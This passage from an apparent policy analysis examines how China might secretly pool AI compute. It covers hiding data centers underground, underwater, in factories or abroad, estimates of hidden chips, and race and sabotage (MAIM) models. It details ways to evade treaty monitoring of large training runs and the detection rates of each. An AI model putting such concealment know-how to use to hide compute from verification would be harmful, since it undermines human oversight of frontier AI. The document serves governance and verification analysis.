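Suppose, for illustration, that a pooled effort had a 30% chance of producing a publicly known body with authority over AI companies, ministries and the military, and that such a body had a 2% chance of appearing without pooling. If an analyst initially thought pooling was 5% likely, finding such a body would raise that estimate to 44%. Not finding one would lower it only to about 3.6%, because the body would probably be secret if it existed.

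Beijing could give the job of coordinating a pooled effort to an existing commission instead of creating a new body. The visible change would then be small. An army officer might join the science commission's meetings, or an unfamiliar office might start summoning the heads of Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile together. State media list the attendees of many official meetings, so analysts can look for combinations of people who had no previous reason to meet.

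### Central control or many competitors?

Specialists draw different conclusions from these documents. Staff at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, emphasize central control. They write in the *China Bulletin* (2026) that Beijing has moved from promoting data centers to "centrally rationing" them. They cite reported guidance that bars local governments and state companies from building small data centers, requires approval for medium ones and restricts large ones to the national hubs. Projects outside the hubs would lose subsidies and access to the grid. Companies that misreported a data center's size would be unable to submit new projects for three years.

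Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, also sees technology policy as sharper and more driven by security than in the last plan, with the state reorganizing its support around control of critical technologies. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China's effort to make its own chips resembles the Manhattan Project, with Huawei coordinating chip factories and equipment makers. That effort is a precedent from a related industry, and it shows that Beijing is willing to organize rival companies around one goal when it considers the goal important enough.

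But on AI models, Chan concludes in written testimony for the same hearing (Chan, 2026) that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to achieve AGI. He sees China competing in efficiency, adoption and robots as well as in models. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the forum that the state doesn't tell companies which models to build, but uses subsidies and purchasing rules to make its preferred choices cheaper. Yu calls the resulting system "managed pluralism".

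Beijing has reasons other than frontier AI to build data centers. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that the government wants them to absorb surplus wind and solar power. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) thinks the reported plan would mainly benefit the economy as a whole.

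The two readings are more compatible than they look, because one is mostly about where data centers are built and the other is about how they are used. The advisory body's staff explain the rationing as a response to waste, since some AI computing centers were running at less than 30% of capacity and others had outdated or unreliable chips. They don't claim that Beijing is preparing a single training effort. A government would want to stop wasteful construction whether or not it planned to pool the remaining computing power.

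Chan attributes China's emphasis on diffusion partly to its shortages of compute and capital, but a shortage of chips also gives the government more reason to pool them. Beijing might do so if it came to think that one very large model mattered more than thousands of factory applications. Officials could still publish plans for hospitals and small businesses during such an effort, as they kept publishing farm policy in 1962.

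The published record still points to diffusion rather than pooled training, mainly because so many separate offices are spending money on diffusion. Shanghai is recruiting operators for its computing marketplace, and Chongqing has to find 10,000 business users by next year. Doing all this just to disguise a pooled training effort would be expensive. The two aims may first conflict over chips. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it couldn't buy enough of them. If the state carriers' new data centers started receiving Huawei's chips ahead of Tencent and ByteDance, that would show that Beijing was putting the carriers first. Analysts could then check whether the carriers sold that capacity to thousands of customers or kept it for one.

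## Concealment and what it costs

Most of the traces described so far are reliable only if nobody is trying to remove them. A government that pooled compute in secret could publish false sales figures for the state carriers, or invent customers for a campus that had only one. These lies would hide the purpose of a data center that outsiders already know about, but hiding the data center itself would cost far more.

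### Why a false purpose is cheaper

Outsiders are already good at finding large sites and estimating their size, but bad at learning what the machines do and who commands them. Beijing would therefore find it easier to hide the purpose of a known facility than to hide the facility itself, because hiding the purpose would mostly mean keeping outsiders as uninformed as they are now.

China has plenty of known sites to choose from, including many of the 250 or more AI data centers that Strider and SCSP counted as built or announced by mid-2024. A working site already has buildings, substations and chillers, so the government could convert it quickly and without construction. If outsiders became suspicious, the operator could describe the campus as an ordinary cloud business, which it would have been until recently. A bunker full of accelerators would be much harder to explain if discovered.

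A known site still needs a believable cover story. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A pooled run would be on a similar scale, since renting 290,000 H100s for 100 days would cost about $1.6 billion. Few civilian projects need that much compute. Serving chatbot users is the most plausible explanation, but a site with real users would also have customer payments, fewer requests at night and complaints about outages.

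Even with the cover story, the project would leave cloud customers short of machines and Tencent and ByteDance waiting for Huawei's chips. Beijing could suppress permits, tenders and scientific papers fairly easily, because it can instruct the organizations that publish them. It has less control over thousands of paying customers, foreign shareholders, and engineers who might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of using human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and careless insiders, as high. A pooled project would have more potential sources than a single company's secret project, because people at several rival firms would know about it.

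### Where a hidden facility could go

A government might still want a hidden facility if it expected inspectors at its known sites or feared an enemy would sabotage them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 H100e, although hiding one that large would be difficult. The 10 MW limit for satellite detection is based on sites that nobody was trying to hide.

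The table compares five options. The costs are rough rankings, not budget estimates.

| Location | Time | Money | Scale and efficiency | Traces that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Probably years of digging | High | Could be large; chips run normally | Excavated rock, power supply, heat |
| Inside an industrial site | Short if the building exists | Lowest of the options inside China | Limited by the site's power supply; chips run normally | Cooling equipment, factory output that doesn't match power use |
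| Underwater | Years for hulls and cables | Highest | Perhaps 100,000 H100e; failures are hard to repair | Shipyards, cable ships, repair visits |
| Dispersed | Dozens of projects at once | Moderate to high | Lower utilization; unproven at the frontier | Many sites and staff, network orders |
| Abroad | Short if capacity is for rent | Rent | Could be large; foreign governments can cut it off | Chip sales, customs records, leases |

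Engineers can reach chips in a cavern as easily as in a warehouse, so most of the extra cost of going underground is for digging. A compact 10 MW facility covers about 2,000 square meters. At that density, the 610 MW needed for the 290,000 H100e run would take about 122,000 square meters. If the halls were 6 meters high, workers would have to remove around 2 million tonnes of rock, not counting access tunnels. That is about 90 truckloads of 30 tonnes every day for two years.

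Mines, railway tunnels and dams also produce a lot of rock, so digging alone would be weaker evidence of a data center than the site's power use and waste heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a site covertly. One such reactor could power 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 MW, but the 610 MW training run would need several.

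Better chips could make these traces smaller. Performance per watt is growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so at that rate the same computing speed would take about 40% as much power after two years. China may not benefit soon, because Huawei's newest accelerators seem to need more power per H100e than its current ones.

A large building program could also affect foreign buyers of Chinese equipment. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the American firm Gladstone AI suggests watching for unexplained delays in deliveries of Chinese-made transformers and generators, since Beijing might be diverting them to its own sites. China's ordinary build-out could cause the same delays.

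Using an existing factory to house the data center would avoid most of the construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser consider ordinary industrial buildings the easiest place to hide a data center, because deliveries and staff movements there look unremarkable (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026). But few factories have 610 MW to spare. An aluminum smelter that makes 400,000 tonnes a year uses about that much. If accelerators replaced the smelting, the power records might look unchanged, but the plant would stop shipping metal and would need far more cooling equipment than a smelter. The suppliers of that equipment would know where they had delivered it.

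Dispersing the chips among sites smaller than 10 MW would require more than 60 sites, or about 100 if slow links reduced utilization to 25%. Low-communication training has made this more feasible, but *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run at only about 0.1% of frontier scale. China's nine-cluster run would amount to about 0.4% of 10^27 FLOP if its chips reached 40% utilization.

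Each small site is hard to find, but a monitor has many chances. If each of 100 sites had an independent 3% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 95%. That discovery might not reveal much, because the site could pass for a small local data center and wouldn't necessarily lead to the other 99.

Renting chips abroad would avoid construction, though the US government is now trying to restrict it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in June that orders bound for Southeast Asia had risen sharply within a year, and many Chinese firms have subsidiaries there. It criticized US guidance that let firms keep operating controlled chips they had bought without a license. A monitor would have better access to sales records, leases and perhaps the buildings than it would inside China. The main difficulty would again be determining what the chips are used for, because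 a landlord in Malaysia may not know what its tenant is training.

### Data centers under the sea

An underwater data center is a sealed steel capsule on the seabed, connected to shore by a cable for power and data. Seawater cools the servers, so the site doesn't need the chillers and cooling towers that analysts count in satellite images.

China already has an underwater data center off the island of Hainan, about 30 meters down. It supports DeepSeek-based assistants that can handle around 7,000 conversations per second, and several companies under US sanctions jointly own it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The site is publicly known and still small. Its operator added a second commercial module, with about 400 servers, in February 2025.

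Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use a much larger underwater data center to evade an AI treaty. Their example site has 100,000 H100e, would draw 150 to 200 MW, and would need about 290 days for the 10^27 FLOP run. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, although no independently verified underwater data center has capsules that powerful.

Supplying power to a data center on the seabed would be feasible, since undersea cables routinely carry a gigawatt or more, and cooling would be easier than on land. The main obstacle would be maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many failures require someone to replug a component or clean dust off a fiber, which nobody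 could do inside a sealed capsule.

Microsoft had more encouraging results off Orkney, where it left 864 servers on the seabed from 2018 to 2020. They failed at about one-eighth the rate of servers on land, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But those servers had no graphics processors and used only 240 kW in total. Nitrogen also wouldn't prevent the failures in optical connections that trouble large AI clusters. A state could install many spare chips and links, or haul capsules up for repair, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays either way.

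They then consider whether a monitor could detect the heat. The warming of the water is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

If a site 100 meters wide released 200 MW of heat into the sea and the heat mixed through 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3°C. Coastal currents are usually faster, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so a thermal satellite would probably miss the site. In calm water the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to detect.

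Listening for the site would work slightly better. Transformers connected to China's 50-hertz grid hum at 100 hertz, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. Those distances are mostly within a country's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from shore, so an outsider would need permission or a covert mission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at similar frequencies, so confirming that the source was a data center would probably require a robotic submarine with sonar, which an alert host could hear.

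The best time to find an underwater site is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards that build large pressure hulls. This surveillance would miss a cable laid before anyone was looking, or one that resembled an ordinary commercial project. But repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the same place while the site was training a model.

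Teague and colleagues conclude that land sites are more likely. Technicians can repair machines normally in a mine or factory, and construction there attracts less attention than a fleet of specialist ships. A finished land site may be easier to find than a finished underwater one, but they think the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs this.

### How much compute China could divert

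The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has estimated how much compute a state could hide in total. On July 9, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the group's proposal to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. In the full scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to locate all AI chips and move them into data centers that both sides can audit.

A supplement on covert projects considers a scenario in which the Chinese government prepares to cheat by diverting chips for a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, since the scenario has about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The median estimate is 1.5 million, five times what the 10^27 FLOP run needs.

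The method starts with all existing chips and subtracts those that the two governments could find. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He estimates that they would find 98.5% of chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the share in large data centers that states could declare at about 99%.

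The estimate assumes that both governments are competent and that the United States is already carrying out the scenario's policies, which it isn't today. It also sets a high standard of evidence, since American analysts could strongly suspect a diversion without having unambiguous proof. Diverting more than 1.4% might be possible only if China accepted being caught, and a smaller diversion could still arouse suspicion. The team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

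Customer records are especially unreliable for China because smuggled chips have no honest sales record. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be roughly a third of China's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If an average chip is about as fast as an H100, the smuggled ones are around 3% of the total, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. That range could still be right, because smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centers that investigators could find by other means.

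Koopmanschap and Barten reach a looser limit with a similar method. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their corporate owners, and probably many of the others. About a million remain unaccounted for, which the two researchers treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A real cluster would probably be much smaller, since those chips are spread around the world among owners with no reason to cooperate.

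Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists ten common objections, none specifically about the estimate of hidden compute. But in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic points out that accelerators mostly wear out after about five years. The team expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so China would have to keep replacing its hidden chips, and each delivery would be another chance to detect the project.

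The same critic estimates an over 70% chance that espionage would uncover a covert project, but this assumes a world that has already dismantled its AI chip industry. Another commenter worries that the two governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. The scenario's team thinks monitors would very likely find a project of about 500,000 H100e eventually, but it is more confident that such a project would progress slowly.

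Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that technology for monitoring data centers doesn't settle who gets to inspect sites linked to the military, where a government has ordinary reasons to refuse entry.

### The military complex near Beijing

Planet Labs, a satellite company, has photographed one such site, a construction area of about 6 square kilometers roughly 30 km southwest of Beijing. Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025) reports that a former US intelligence official told the Financial Times it was probably a new secure command center. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills.

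Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits the China-Russia Report, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that Beijing Military City could hide an AI campus. His reasons are that the complex is enormous and heavily guarded, some of the construction appears to be underground, and a nearby lake could provide cooling. He also argues that frontier training works best on one large campus.

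The complex is large enough for the 290,000 H100e run, which would need about 12 hectares of floor space, or 2% of the site's area. But space isn't a constraint, since thousands of places in China have 12 hectares to spare. A hardened command center would also need guards and underground rooms, so seeing them hardly changes the odds that the complex contains an AI campus. American analysts misread security at Baotou in much the same way.

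In Teague and colleagues' model of calm water, 150 MW of heat warms a sheltered body of water by 0.7 to 2.4°C. The 610 MW run would produce about four times as much heat and would warm the same water by roughly 3 to 10°C. These numbers are only a guide, because the lake near the complex has its own depth and circulation. A satellite would probably detect that much warming, although Webster suggests that the lake could partly mask the heat. In winter, the heat might also keep part of the lake unfrozen when other lakes around Beijing froze.

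Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex and describes his search for data center equipment as preliminary and non-specialist. ChatGPT generated the article's picture of excavators. Webster adds that a government running a covert program would try to hide the evidence. This is true, but it applies equally to every other guarded site in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this one.

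Better evidence would be a substation and power lines able to carry several hundred megawatts, or cooling equipment far beyond what offices and bunkers need. An analyst would still have to find out where the accelerators came from, because a military data center would count as pooling only if they came from several organizations or from deliveries meant for those organizations.

### A larger pool is harder to hide

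The number of machines would largely determine how well Beijing could keep the effort secret, wherever it put them. The table applies the earlier power and rent figures to different shares of the 1.8 million H100e inside China. The rent increases assume that the chips come from a single rental market and use price elasticities of 1 and 0.5.

| Share taken | H100e | Time for the 10^27 FLOP run | Power | Rise in rents |
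|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 4.4 years | 38 MW | 1–2% |
| 5% | 90,000 | 11 months | 190 MW | 5–11% |
| 16% | 290,000 | 100 days | 610 MW | 19–42% |
| 50% | 900,000 | 32 days | 1.9 GW | 100–300% |

This year's 48% rise in H100 rental prices near Beijing would easily hide the effect of a 5% share. But that share, 90,000 H100e, is only slightly more than Huawei already has at Horinger. A company with a campus that size could do the same run alone, so the government would gain little by pooling. At a 50% share, every major cloud company would be turning customers away, and no cover story would last long.

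A 16% share is harder to judge. Beijing could divide the loss among many companies and blame American export controls. Most customers could not know the real reason, but the companies' executives would, and outsiders could compare the companies' results. The effect would be milder if Beijing took new chips from Huawei's factories instead of machines already in use, because customers would lose only what they had expected to receive.

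CSIS expects China to concentrate its compute in clusters of 100,000 or more processors and to conceal its strengths and weaknesses from the United States. China could plausibly do both with a cluster of 100,000 H100e, about 6% of the domestic stock, but the two aims would conflict more as the cluster grew.

Beijing could reduce the conflict by starting with idle machines. But these may be outdated or unreliable, and paying customers are already competing for the large, modern clusters that a frontier run needs.

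## How detectability changes the incentive to race

If a pooled effort large enough to matter is hard to hide, Washington would probably learn about it. Theorists disagree about whether that would make the world safer. A state that can see its rival's progress may relax if the rival is far behind, or cut corners on safety if the rival is close.

### A race in which knowledge can do harm

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

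score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and let the stronger one have a capability of 1.5.

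- If each team knows only its own capability, the leader's best choice is a safety level of 0.75. The chance of disaster is 25%, however strong the rival is.
- If both capabilities are known and the rival's is 0.5, the rival can't score more than 0.5 even without precautions. The leader can match that with complete safety, so the chance of disaster is zero.
- If both are known and the rival's is 1.2, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3. The chance of disaster is 70%.

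Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. But the result depends on the other two numbers. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams. A higher µ means capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

| Enmity (*e*) | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
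|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but it requires teams not to know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That assumption poorly describes developers who now routinely train frontier models.

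Suppose pooling raises the capability of China's best developer from 0.5 to 1.2. If the United States is at 1.5 and can see both numbers, the risk rises from zero to 70%. If it can see neither, the risk stays at 25%. In this example, most of the danger from pooling comes from Washington's reaction. But the model doesn't let Washington build more data centers, sabotage the project or negotiate. It also assumes that pooling would help that much, which is doubtful if the machines are of different kinds and far apart.

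### When a small lead isn't enough

In the Armstrong model the top score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. With scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is:

exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and 77% when it is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, letting the rivals see each other's capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above that.

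Nobody knows what *m* is for frontier AI, and governments' beliefs about it may matter more than its true value. A government that expects superintelligence within weeks of some breakthrough will act as if *m* is very high, while one that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has little reason to panic over a close rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with several historical races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race. Both cases fit the model's prediction that close rivals are more dangerous when they can see each other's progress.

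The missile gap is more useful for understanding pooling, because the Soviet program was real but American officials badly misjudged its size. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force thought the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information would have removed the reason for the early buildup. But the United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so correcting the estimate did not stop the program that the mistaken estimate had helped start.

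These cases illustrate the model but don't test it well, since it is easy to find a few races that fit any theory. Another model gives a different answer about wide gaps. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and co-authors finds that when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race riskier. A state that is far behind may gamble out of desperation.

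Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a study in which 338 people played rival companies in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying. Players could see their rival's last move and position, and those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. When the players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the safe player would choose the unsafe option next.

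Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the data supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. The setback also affected only the reckless player, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone. Since every player could see the rival, the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have been safer. Players were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe, which suggests that they copy caution as well as recklessness.

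### The case for letting rivals look

Arms control relies on states being able to detect whether their rivals are racing ahead. A state may be willing to hold back as long as its rival does too, but not if the rival could secretly overtake it.

Monitoring can reduce how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back is worthwhile. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 1 from racing, 2 if both sides hold back, and −3 if it holds back while the rival secretly races ahead. Without monitoring, holding back is worthwhile only if the state is more than 80% confident that the rival will do the same. If monitoring has a 90% chance of exposing a secret race early enough for the state to resume racing and get 1, the required confidence falls to 29%. With only a 50% chance of timely exposure, it is 67%.

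Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and they recommend building trust and merging projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy. The race models and the arms-control argument can both be right because they apply to different situations. Seeing a close rival often makes the race more dangerous when states can only choose how recklessly to race, but states that can also agree not to race need to see each other to keep the agreement.

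In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that a state with too little information may attack out of fear, while one with a great deal may attack because it is confident of winning. However, a state's belief that it still has time to respond can be stabilizing.

Nuclear rivals had that time because each could retaliate after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an AI race has no equivalent. In its nuclear model, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because waiting keeps a state alive. In its AI model, waiting doesn't prevent a catastrophe, because the rival may cause one anyway, so the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make either side more willing to wait.

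### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose replacing retaliation with sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate its rivals and might even neutralize their nuclear weapons.
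2. The rivals couldn't trust promises of good behavior. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger them too.
3. They would be able to see the project coming.
4. They would be able to disable it, starting with covert sabotage and, if that failed, moving up to open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centers.
5. Every state knows this, so none should expect a bid for sole control to succeed.

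The fourth step is plausible for now. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. It adds that security at most AI labs is lax and that a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years.

The third step is much less secure. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Satellites can show a large data center, but not what its machines are doing. Pooling is also a poor indicator of a recursion, because one company could start one on its own campus, and a pooled effort could train a large model without attempting one.

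Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, have similar doubts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects mutual sabotage to be stable only if states can see each other's projects well. It says visibility is probably high today because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the limits that states are supposed to enforce are unclear and impossible to monitor.

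Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes the fullest version of this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because much of the advance was in its methods.
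- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories and sites.
- Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so the monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

The last point has some support from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which reports that theft of models or methods was among the most common events in every game.

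Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing program. China's actual plans are close to this example, and its reported $295 billion network of data centers could easily cause the same false alarm. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which American spies overlook a new type of model and China reaches superintelligence first.

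The two errors are connected, because a government that greatly fears missing a project will act on weak evidence. Suppose that sabotage would certainly work. It then looks worthwhile once

probability of a bid for dominance > cost of sabotage ÷ cost of letting the bid succeed

If a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the confrontation that sabotage would cause, sabotage is justified once the probability of a bid for dominance passes 10%. An analyst who starts 5% confident that Beijing is pooling chips for such a bid needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1 to reach that threshold. Finding five rivals' finished campuses idle while another filled up has an illustrative ratio of 4, which would raise the analyst's confidence from 5% to 17%. Washington would then attack, even though there would still be about a five in six chance that no such project existed.

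Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it. They want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and to adopt transparency measures. Hendrycks and colleagues had compared such measures to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to begin with limited interference, which would do less damage than an early missile strike if the alarm proved false.

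MAIM's proponents are right that a frightened government might consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. But they also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage. Governments would then face less backlash for it and would want less evidence before acting. Smaller attacks would each do less harm but would probably happen more often. The proponents' best answer is transparency, but that requires Beijing and Washington to agree, and inspection rights are hard to negotiate.

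MAIM is also in tension with the race models. It assumes that a lead in AI could be decisive, which is when visibility is most dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Its supporters therefore have to rely on the threat of sabotage to outweigh the temptation to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but calls a permanent halt implausible because algorithms and hardware would keep improving.

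### An announced, suspected or undetected project

What Washington would do about a pooled effort probably depends on how it found out:

| | What Washington would know | Probable response | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the project exists and who commands it | Speed up American AI; perhaps offer talks | Officials think China is close behind |
| Suspected | Large sites and ambiguous signs | Spy more, tighten chip controls, race as a precaution | Missing a real project seems worse than a false alarm |
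| Undetected | Nothing new | Continue competing with known Chinese companies | The secret lasts until the model is ready |

If China announced the effort, other countries would learn who commands it, which is otherwise the hardest thing to establish. China might also exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles, although satellites and chip estimates would now make a bluff about size easier to expose. A pool of 290,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) would be about 1.4% of the world's AI chips, if the average chip is about as fast as an H100. A confident US government could treat that as the wide-gap case and keep its safety standards.

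The reaction to Sputnik suggests that detecting a pooled Chinese effort might not weaken the American incentive to race. Officials could call for a matching project, arguing that superintelligence would decide the balance of power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes this should fear a race, because the same belief gives the other side a reason to go to war. It also argues that a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and weaken liberal democracy.

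If Beijing announced the project, it could try to make the news less alarming by limiting the project's size or inviting foreign observers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about American policy, suggests that making rivals more confident that they would not be "trampled" might be enough to avert a preventive war.

Pooling might even reduce racing among Chinese developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which dividing an industry's resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. Merging Chinese developers could reverse that effect within China. But the model covers firms that share a fixed pool of resources, and the merged project would be a stronger rival to American companies.

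Suspicion is probably the most dangerous of the three situations if officials fear missing a project much more than raising a false alarm. They wouldn't have Beijing's account of the project's aims, and they couldn't negotiate over something Beijing denied. Some responses would also make later evidence harder to read. For example, tighter chip controls would raise the price of renting AI chips in China and delay Chinese models, and analysts would be watching for both as signs of a project.

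If officials expected AI to improve gradually, they would have good reason to wait for better evidence. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state with gradually improving rivals loses more by attacking than by waiting, while an abrupt jump in capability gives the weaker side a stronger reason to strike. Their argument concerns the state that is behind, so an American government that believed it was ahead would have less reason to attack, unless it thought pooling was about to put China ahead.

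An undetected project would cause no immediate escalation, because Washington wouldn't know there was anything to react to. In the numerical example, the risk stays at 25% instead of jumping to 70%. This is the argument for secrecy, and South Africa's bomb program fits it, though South Africa was not trying to overtake a superpower. If Beijing's project succeeded, Washington would learn of it when there was least time to respond, and the threat of sabotage would not have deterred the project.

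Beijing would also have to plan for the possibility that the project is discovered. It might rush the training run, or skip outside safety tests that could expose the project. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect, so it probably understates the danger of a secret race.

### Warning time

A signal helps only if it arrives early enough for someone to use it:

useful warning = time left in the run when the evidence becomes convincing − time needed to respond

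The effect of detectability on the incentive to race depends heavily on the form of pooling. The figures below assume a 100-day training run and use the earlier estimates for construction and company reporting.

| Evidence | When it appears | Time left before the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land for a new campus | About 12 to 20 months before the first building opens | At least 15 to 23 months |
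| Orders for links between sites | Before the run, perhaps by months | Over 3 months |
| Sudden rise in chip rents after requisition | Within days of the machines being taken | About 3 months |
| Cloud companies' quarterly results | About a month after the run ends | None |

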